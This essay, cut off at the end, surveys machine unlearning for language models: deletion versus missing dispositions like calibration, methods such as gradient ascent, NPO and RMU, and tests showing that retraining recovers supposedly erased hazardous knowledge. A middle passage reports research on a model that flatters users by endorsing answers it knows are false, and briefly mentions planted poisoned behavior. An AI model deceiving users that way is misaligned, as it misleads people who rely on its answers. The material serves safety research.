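# Which Language Model Failures Can Be Removed by Forgetting, and Which Need New Learning

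## How a language model learns, and what it means to make it forget

A large language model is a program that generates text using probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. This training gives the model grammar and general knowledge, but also material its developers would rather it did not have, such as private details, copyrighted passages and knowledge useful for making weapons. Machine unlearning is the field of research that tries to remove such material without training a new model. The field grew out of data protection law and the "right to be forgotten", but its scope has since widened. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists toxic language, social bias and false statements among the problems on which researchers have tried it. Deletion does not obviously suit all of these problems.

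*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, responded to queries with one person's full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number, all from its training data. Deletion looks like the natural fix for a leaked phone number, because the model learned it from the training text and would be no worse without it.

Some leaks do not come from a model's memory. When the journalist Matt Novak tested several chatbots in 2026, one searched for phone numbers and delivered real ones, and changing the model's memory would not stop that. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a case in which a user wanted a train company's number and Meta's assistant gave a private individual's instead, but that alone does not show that the model had memorized the number. *Scalable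 Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) separated memorized information from invented information by checking 15,000 outputs for strings that looked like personal information, then searching for those strings in a large collection of text.

An invented birthday is harder to make a model forget. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a legal complaint about a similar failure on behalf of a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as the activist Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for him, and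 OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase it, saying that this was not possible. One can object to that answer on legal grounds, but the technical difficulty is real, because a model that makes up a new date each time may have no stored date to erase.

### How training changes a model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

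$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Deletion is difficult mainly because the model doesn't store each fact in a separate entry, as a database would, and a weight that helps produce one phone number also affects many unrelated outputs.

Each training step computes the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for an input $x$ and the text $y$ that should follow it. The loss falls as the model gives $y$ a higher probability, from about 4.6 at 1% to about 0.7 at 50%. The gradient measures how a slight change to each weight would change the loss. The step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes $y$ more likely. Many unlearning methods start from the reverse of this step, which makes $y$ less likely, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025)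 explain in *SoK*.

The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so when a reversed step makes one continuation less likely, it makes others more likely. That may be good enough for a memorized phone number, but it is less helpful for an invented birthday. After "15 June" becomes less likely, the model can still give any of 364 other dates, 363 of them wrong, or say "I don't know", and the reversed step does not favor "I don't know" over another guess.

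Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first, uses by far the most text, and trains the model to minimize the loss above. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, while a model cannot work out a birthday from patterns and must have seen it in training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays, even when the training text contains no errors. The result applies to models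 after pretraining and before any attempt to correct them.

Fine-tuning continues the training, using the same calculation, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating a fixed text. A person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Since all these stages change the same weights, an unwanted output can originate in any of them.

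### What an unlearned model should look like

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen material. The forget set contains the examples it should lose, and the retain set contains those on which it must perform as well as before. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on a bank's data that must not reveal a customer's income. The forget set would include the records stating that income. In principle the retain set is everything else, but in practice researchers use a sample because the full pretraining data is too large and varied.

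How would one know that unlearning had worked? The usual standard compares the result with a model that never saw the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) states it compactly. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $A$ the training procedure. The original model has weights $A(D)$. The ideal model has weights

$$\theta_{\text{retr}} = A(D \setminus D_f)$$

that is, the weights that the same procedure would have produced from the data without the forget set. Actually carrying out that training is exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and tries to get close to the ideal one by cheaper means. Ren and colleagues measure closeness by comparing the two models' output probabilities.

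Exact unlearning is rarely practical for a large model because it needs the whole training set and most of the original compute. This also makes the standard hard to test, since the reference model usually does not exist. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark, TOFU, that avoids this problem by using invented data. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, who cannot have appeared in its pretraining data. They can then produce a second model with little compute, leaving out the forget set, and compare the two. It is unclear how far results on a few made-up biographies carry over to material scattered through pretraining data.

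The standard also makes the difference between the two opening failures more precise. For the phone number, the forget set is the text containing the number, and the ideal model is one that never read it. For the birthday, suppose that no false date appears anywhere in the training data. Then the forget set is empty, $D \setminus D_f$ is simply $D$, and the "ideal" model is the one that already invents birthdays. Putting the few true mentions of the date into the forget set would only make matters worse. (If the model had picked up a false date from a web page, there would be something to delete.)

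Some researchers avoid an empty forget set by changing its definition. Liu, Dou and colleagues let it include any output that people do not want, whatever the prompt and whether or not the training data contained it, so an invented birthday qualifies. But there is then no reference model, since there is no data to leave out. *Position* (2026) argues that "unlearning" should not be used this broadly, and that other goals need their own names and guarantees. It also makes the practical objection that many benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing an answer when asked directly, which is possible without removing any influence of the training data. This objection seems right as a point about evidence, though the broader use of the word is now common.

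### Removal, suppression and data filtering

Forgetting, in the broad sense, is any intervention meant only to make a model lose something. These interventions can leave the model's weights in quite different states.

Removal means that nobody can recover the information from the weights. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to achieve this, a 2021 training scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into portions and trains a separate component on each. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the component whose portion held the data, this time without that data. The guarantee is strong, but the developer has to adopt SISA before training, because it is of little use for a model that has already been trained the ordinary way.

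Suppression stops a model from outputting information, though its weights may still hold it. According to noyb, OpenAI said in the Schrems dispute that it could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything about him. This kind of block doesn't change the model's weights.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that people who treat removal and suppression as interchangeable will misjudge what a method can do for legal compliance. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough to keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers. They also note growing evidence that many methods meant to remove information only suppress it.

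Data filtering acts earlier, by leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint about OpenAI's handling of a person's data. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs. It said it could search its training data for a specific identifier such as an email address, but it had no index of people and could not find every passage that mentioned the complainant. Filtering meets the train-without-it standard only for the passages it catches, and it does not change models that already exist.

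### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no support. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer: a term from statistics, the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Hallucinations are harder to spot when they are mixed with correct information. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen describes a complaint from Norway about a ChatGPT output which claimed that a man had murdered two of his children. The crime was fictitious, but the output included his full name and details that resembled his real life.

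Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. It can greatly reduce errors. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Since the share of correct answers hardly differed, the newer model seems to have made fewer errors mostly by abstaining where the older one guessed, rather than by knowing more. However, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate but would be useless.

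Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard illustration from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. For a language model, one can ask it to attach a percentage to each answer and then count how often it is right. (The mathematical results of Kalai and colleagues concern a different and weaker kind of calibration, which involves the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts. Pretraining tends to produce that kind, and such models still hallucinate.)

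The most common summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states either 90% or 60% confidence for each.

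| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the 90% group and slightly underconfident in the 60% group, and taking absolute values keeps these errors from canceling out. A model can have a low calibration error without being informative. This one is right 71 times out of 100, so if it assigned 71% confidence to every answer, its error would be zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell good answers from bad ones.

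The same example shows that deleting mistakes and improving calibration are separate jobs. If the model said 75% wherever it now says 90%, and 65% wherever it now says 60%, its calibration error would drop to zero without any of its answers changing. Suppose instead that someone deleted all 29 wrong answers, so that the model abstained on those questions and kept its stated confidence on the rest. All 71 remaining answers would be correct, 45 of them at 90% confidence and 26 at 60%. The calibration error would then be (45/71) × 0.10 + (26/71) × 0.40, or about 0.21, nearly double the original figure. Most users would still prefer this model because it no longer makes mistakes.

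## Learned content, missing dispositions and the cases in between

A developer could have prevented the phone number leak by leaving some text out of the training data, but nobody knows of any text whose omission would stop a model from inventing birthdays. Two definitions make this contrast more precise.

Learned content is specific information that a model took from identifiable training material and can reproduce or use. In the notation introduced above, a failure comes from learned content if someone could name a forget set $D_f$ such that the model $A(D \setminus D_f)$ no longer fails in that way. The forget set has to be specific to the failure. Otherwise every failure would qualify, because removing all the training text would stop the model from inventing birthdays, for example, but would also remove its useful abilities.

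A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as admitting uncertainty, across many inputs. A missing disposition is a desirable tendency that a model lacks or does not show. No forget set would help, because the model would still lack the tendency whichever passages the developer left out.

Some failures fit neither definition well. One such failure is an acquired disposition, an undesirable tendency that some stage of training put into the model. Flattery is the usual example. A model may learn to agree with users because people gave agreeable answers higher ratings. Flattery comes from training, as learned content does, but it affects answers on many subjects, including ones that never came up at that stage, so it can't be traced to a particular passage.

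The other intermediate class is the unused signal. A model's internal state may differ between learned answers and guesses without that difference affecting its output. Strictly speaking, this is a missing disposition of the "does not show" kind. It gets its own class because the remedy may be much smaller, since training would only have to connect the output to a signal that already exists.

### Related distinctions in the literature

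*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* sorts what people want a model to unlearn into three categories. Observed information is data that appeared in training, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information did not appear in training, but the model can derive it from data that did. If one text places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's house in Philadelphia, the model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are more complex combinations of information, such as "Spiderman" or the ability to reason mathematically. The paper describes the line between latent information and higher-order concepts as somewhat arbitrary.

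Only observed information can be removed in the strict sense, because developers can find it in the data and take it out before training. For other information, they have to rely on suppression, which the paper considers closer to alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) than to unlearning.

This is a useful warning that it can be hard to tell where a piece of learned content ends. A password is a single string, but the formula for a toxic molecule may follow from an ordinary high school chemistry course, and deleting all of high school chemistry would remove a lot of useful knowledge. However, the scheme sorts information by how directly it appeared in training, and a tendency to say "I don't know" is not information in that sense.

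*Position* distinguishes deletion requests defined by a dataset, such as "Forget these 500 documents," from those defined by a policy, such as "Forget Stephen King." The second kind requires someone to decide whether the request covers his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. The paper also introduces derived capabilities, which are abilities or habits that a model got from the forget set but that extend well beyond it. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to math problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Making the model refuse those problems does not unlearn the data, because the general improvement remains. Since derived capabilities include stylistic habits and behavior that an attacker planted, they are the closest published concept to the acquired disposition.

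*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting. The lowest, behavioral suppression, corresponds to suppression as described earlier. The middle level, representation-level attenuation, weakens the material inside the model, but someone may still recover part of it. The highest, true forgetting, corresponds to the train-without-it standard described earlier, and none of the methods reviewed in the paper achieves it.

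These levels measure how deeply a method has worked, so they apply to any failure that someone tries to remove by forgetting. The survey discusses hallucination separately and describes unlearning as poorly suited to it because there is no specific training example to remove. Yet it also lists representation-level attenuation as the appropriate defense against hallucinations. It is hard to see how one would weaken an association without knowing what it is or where it came from, so the negative judgment seems safer.

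None of these works sorts failures by whether fixing them requires adding something to the model. The four classes above and the three tests below are an attempt to do that, and readers probably won't find them elsewhere under these names.

### Three tests

The source test is whether the failure would vanish if some identifiable training material had been left out. The ideal check is to retrain the model without that material, but this is usually too expensive. One substitute is to search the training data for the unwanted output. Another, if fine-tuning is the suspected cause, is to examine the model as it was just before fine-tuning, which *Position* accepts as a stand-in for a retrained model. If that earlier model does not show the failure, fine-tuning probably caused it.

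A failure passes the silence test if fixing it only requires the model to stop producing some output. A quick check is to imagine a model that gives no answer to the relevant questions. If that model would count as fixed, forgetting has a good chance of working.

The list test is whether a failure consists of a list of items or of a faulty relation between what the model knows and what it says. Items on a list can be removed one at a time, but a faulty relation has no items to remove, because the same words may be right in one context and wrong in another.

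The source test deserves the most weight because it nearly restates the definition of learned content. The silence and list tests are easier to apply because they require only a clear description of the failure.

### Six failures

| Failure | Would it vanish without some identifiable material? | Would silence count as success? | List or relation? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password | Yes | Yes | List | Learned content |
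| Popular misconception | Yes, but the material is widely scattered | Partly | List | Learned content |
| Invented software package | For some names | Against attackers, yes; for the user, no | Open-ended list | Learned content for some names, missing disposition for others |
| Flattery | Yes, if "material" includes ratings | No | Relation | Acquired disposition |
| Overconfidence | Probably not entirely | No | Relation | Missing disposition, possibly an unused signal |
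| Ignorance of recent events | No | No | List | None of the four |

The leaked password is the easy case, but deleting it does not guarantee that the model will never produce it again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that a model retrained without a particular phone number could still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. The chance of this is negligible for a password of 12 random characters, but not for "123456", which appears in many other documents. *Position* holds that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give information that remains in data the developer may use.

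The myth that people use only 10% of their brains is a popular misconception that a model learns from text. It appears on a huge number of pages, including those that debunk it. If a developer managed to delete them all, the model would be trained on neither the myth nor the correction, and it might well answer wrongly when asked. Not answering would be better than repeating the myth, but to give users the truth, developers have to keep the correction in the training data or add it.

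Invented software packages are the most mixed case. Programmers install ready-made components, called packages, from public registries, and models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malware under it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming prompts to five models from four companies and collected 2,282 invented names, 104 of which came from all five models. Churilov suggests that the models may overlap because tutorials call a real package by an informal name, which the models repeat, or because the models apply a naming convention where it does not hold. A name repeated from tutorials is learned content, but a name built from a convention may not appear in any training text, which would leave nothing to delete. The data do not show which explanation is right.

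The list of invented package names is also open-ended. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Ghostbusters* that standard unlearning needs a finite forget set known in advance, but nobody can list the invented names until the model produces them. The list can also change while the model stays the same. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, so those packages now existed. Whether a name is an error depends partly on the registry, so this failure looks more like a faulty relation than a list of wrong names.

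Flattery is clearly a faulty relation between a certain kind of context and a certain kind of answer. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, describe a model that knew where Concorde was assembled and answered correctly when asked neutrally. When it was instructed to please the user and the user guessed wrong, the model restated the truth in its written reasoning and then endorsed the guess. Tang and Khanna call this deception because the model asserts something it does not hold true. Correcting it requires removing the faulty relation, since deleting the fact about Concorde would only make things worse.

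Silence would not count as success here either, and the data in *RepSelect* (2026) reflect this. The forget set contains flattering replies to 250 prompts and the retain set contains impartial replies to the same prompts, so a model that stopped answering them would lose the flattery but fail on the retain set. On the source test, Tang and Khanna cite earlier work that traces flattery to preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. So flattery has a source in the training material, if that term covers ratings as well as text.

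Overconfidence fails the silence and list tests for the reason given earlier for calibration error. A statement of 90% confidence is appropriate after some answers and not others, so deleting the phrase would not fix the problem. The source test is harder to apply. Training text is full of confident statements, but removing them would not teach a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. Later training may have made the problem worse, in which case part of it is an acquired disposition. If the model also has a usable internal signal of its own uncertainty, the rest of the problem is a failure to use that signal.

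Ignorance of recent events falls outside the four classes. A model whose training data ends in March does not contain the result of a June election. It lacks content, and only new information will help, whether through more training or a search tool. Two related failures do fit the classes. If the model names the previous officeholder, that outdated fact is learned content, though deleting it would not supply the new name. If the model also fails to warn that its information may be old, it has a missing disposition as well.

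### The argument against forgetting as a cure for missing dispositions

The definitions lead to a general argument:

1. At best, forgetting yields the model that would have existed without the material.
2. A disposition that no training instilled is absent from that model too.
3. So forgetting cannot supply that disposition.

*Position* comes close to this argument. It concedes that a perfectly unlearned model may give plausible but wrong answers, because the evidence it needed is gone. The paper does not count this against unlearning, since it holds that unlearning was never supposed to guarantee a factual model.

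For removal and data filtering, the premise about the best case is nearly true by definition. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how such models behave in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while filtering medical text out of the training data, in some runs token by token. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On health questions that people commonly search for, an AI judge rated the token-filtered model's answers ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model, and four times less relevant and coherent. Rathi and Radford still had to train the filtered models to refuse medical questions. These models generalized better from that training than the unfiltered one did, so ignorance of medicine seems to have made refusal easier to teach.

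Forgetting can also make a disposition harder to teach. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies of toxic language, in which models trained on less of it were harder to teach to respond well to toxic queries. A model may sometimes need to know a subject to learn how to handle it, though the medical result suggests this is not a general rule.

#### Training may have pushed against the disposition

The premise about absent dispositions is ambiguous. "No training instilled it" may mean that nothing in the training data encourages the disposition, or that some data encourages it but other data overrides it, so the finished model does not show it. In the second case, leaving out the overriding data would bring the disposition back, and the conclusion would be false. This is a realistic possibility, since pretraining might give a model a fair sense of its own reliability and later training might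 then reward it for sounding sure.

The best reply is to narrow the argument to exclude failures in which later training overrode a good tendency. Such a failure is an acquired disposition, and the source test should reveal it, because the model from before that stage would not have the problem. Forgetting can help there, in principle. The narrowed argument still covers invented birthdays, because undoing all the later training gives back the pretrained model, to which Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on false answers applies.

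Undoing a stage of training is also difficult in practice. *Position* describes experiments with poisoned data, meaning training examples designed to plant a harmful behavior. The researchers used exactly these examples as the forget set, but existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior.

#### Suppression may bring out something else

Another objection is that the argument does not cover suppression, which need not approximate a model that never saw the material. Suppression may make an output far less likely than it would be in such a model, and some of the freed probability could go to "I don't know".

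This is correct, so the argument does not rule out more abstention after suppression. But any such gain depends on what the model was already likely to say, and it may not be real. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examines models after gradient ascent, the reversed training step from the previous section, and after a gentler variant called negative preference optimization. In multiple-choice tests, these models often picked the "I don't know" option, which was always last. After randomizing where that option appeared, the researchers concluded that the models had mostly been favoring the last position.

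Results on software packages are more favorable to suppression. Spracklen and colleagues combined two components, one that suppresses invented names and one that reinforces valid names, then tested each alone. The figures below are the share of package names that the models invented.

| Model | Before | Reinforcement only | Suppression only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
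| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 24.1% | 7.1% | 6.1% |

On the larger model, suppression accounted for nearly all of the reduction in invented package names. This is evidence against any claim that forgetting is useless for hallucinations, but it does not show that suppression taught the model which packages exist. The measure only counts invented names, so a model can do well by avoiding them. The larger model's average score on coding tests also fell from 77.4 to 62.0 with suppression only, and to 73.2 with both components. The method relied on a package registry to label every name as real or invented. Those labels are information from outside the model, and most factual questions have no such registry.

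Some methods called unlearning include the desired response in their training data. Ren and colleagues classify training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression, while *Position* considers it a form of alignment. Such training can produce abstention, but it does so by adding examples of abstention, so it does not show that forgetting alone can create a disposition. When a paper reports that unlearning improved a disposition, it is worth checking whether the training data showed the model what to do instead.

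#### A disposition may be only the absence of a bad habit

Perhaps a model only has to stop deceiving to be honest and stop guessing to be humble. If so, removing these bad habits is enough, and the model needs no new learning.

Research on flattery partly supports this objection. Tang and Khanna used only examples in which the model gave the right answer in a neutral context and a false one under pressure. They trained the model toward its own honest answers, adding a short acknowledgment of the pressure. On new questions, this reduced deception from over 50% to under 3%. They describe the method as preserving what the model already did, without teaching it anything new. Yet methods that only suppressed the deceptive answers left much of the deception in place, which Tang and Khanna attribute to not specifying a replacement. So even though the model could already answer honestly, it needed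 training examples of honest answers to do so reliably under pressure.

Guessing is a harder case for the objection. A flattering model answers honestly once the pressure is gone, but the model that invented Kalai's birthday guessed even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Removing an output is also not enough to stop a model from guessing, because the model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Without that ability, removing the habit of guessing would make it withhold correct answers along with wrong ones. Whether a disposition is only the absence of a bad habit therefore depends on what the model does once the habit is gone, which researchers have to find out separately for each disposition.

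## Erasing secrets and hazardous knowledge

Forgetting should work best on learned content. A memorized address comes from identifiable text, and a model that no longer gives out the address counts as fixed. Hazardous knowledge is similar, since a chatbot that has no knowledge of how to weaponize a virus cannot explain it. But most methods for changing a trained model leave much of the content in its weights, and the best results come from models that never learned it.

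### Three ways to change a trained model

Gradient ascent repeats the reversed training step over the whole forget set. In symbols, it lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$. The hope is that this undoes the steps by which the model learned those examples.

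This loss has no lowest value. Halving a probability lowers the loss by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 50% to 25% or from 0.002% to 0.001%. The method therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages everything else those weights do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early avoids the worst of the damage, but the right time to stop varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

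The usual remedy is to add a second term that continues ordinary training on the retain set, with a number $\lambda$ to set its weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Gradient ascent with this addition is called gradient difference. The two terms push the same weights in different directions, so the addition slows the damage but does not remove its cause.

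Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped the better answer and treated each forget example as the worse one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

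Here $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss does have a floor, because it approaches zero as the example becomes very unlikely. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when the example is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to about 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely. By then the example hardly changes the model's weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

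Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Consistent with this, when the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that both preserved most of the model's general ability and gave outputs that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of a retrained model. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but false. Unexpectedly, giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular facts.

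Both of these methods work on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on its internal state. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

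where $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at that layer in the changed model, $h_0(x)$ for those in the original, and $D_r$ for the retain set. The direction $u$ is random and stays fixed, $c$ sets how far along it the target lies, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term drags the activations for hazardous text toward a meaningless point, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second term holds the activations for harmless text where they were.

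*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, reports that changing the chosen layer and the two before it is enough. All other layers keep their original weights, including any that contributed to hazardous answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes an implementation in which researchers choose the target layer and the layers to update separately, so the changes can be confined to fewer layers or spread across more. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) says RMU remains one of the most widely used methods, but criticizes it for collapsing the activations for all the forget text to a single point. The paper's alternative requires only that the activations contain no information about the next word, so they can still differ in other ways.

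WMDP is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves, so researchers can publish them. Each has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, along with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

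| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

None of the three older methods in the comparison came close to this. One of them left Zephyr's biology score at 59.5 and still cut its general knowledge score to 44.7. But RMU also caused losses that the MMLU average doesn't show. Zephyr kept its college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general encyclopedia text, so nothing in training distinguished ordinary virology from the dangerous kind. The researchers had collected retain sets on the specific subjects, but found that RMU worked better without them because they tended to teach the model the unwanted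 material again.

### What the weights still hold

A model can score low on a test and still retain the knowledge. To check for this, the WMDP paper trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers off the activations of the changed models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the paper takes as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information. That inference is weak because RMU scrambles activations by design, so probing them provides little evidence about what the weights still store.

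Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test aimed at the weights. They begin with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the trained weights. An unlearning method $U$ has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind give no clue to which year is correct:

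$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, treated as a random variable, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

The retraining test approximates this condition. It needs a collection of facts so unrelated that knowing some doesn't help with the rest, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The researcher applies an unlearning method to all of them, retrains the model on some, and tests it on the others. If accuracy on the others rises, the weights must still have held those facts after unlearning, and the method had only stopped the model from using them.

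Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. In each run they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Three of their datasets contained things the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. They tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. Their measure was

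$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the 157 untaught facts. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. So no method came close to halving accuracy once retraining had done its work.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on retained material had fallen to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. This counts against the idea that the methods fail only because they have to preserve the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that the WMDP researchers had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

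Two lines of work suggest why the content survives. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly shifts activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that further training easily reverses such shifts. The paper proposes confining the change to directions in which they vary less. Ren and colleagues review evidence of a different weakness in gradient ascent. Researchers compared a model's internal representations of three groups of questions about invented authors: those it had supposedly forgotten, those it had kept, and some it had never seen. After real forgetting, the forgotten questions should look like the unseen ones. Instead, the kept and unseen questions stayed close together and the forgotten ones formed a separate cluster, so the model still recognized them. The model seems to have learned to act ignorant whenever the forgotten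 material appears, since putting a forgotten question next to an ordinary one could also stop it from answering the ordinary one.

#### Private information

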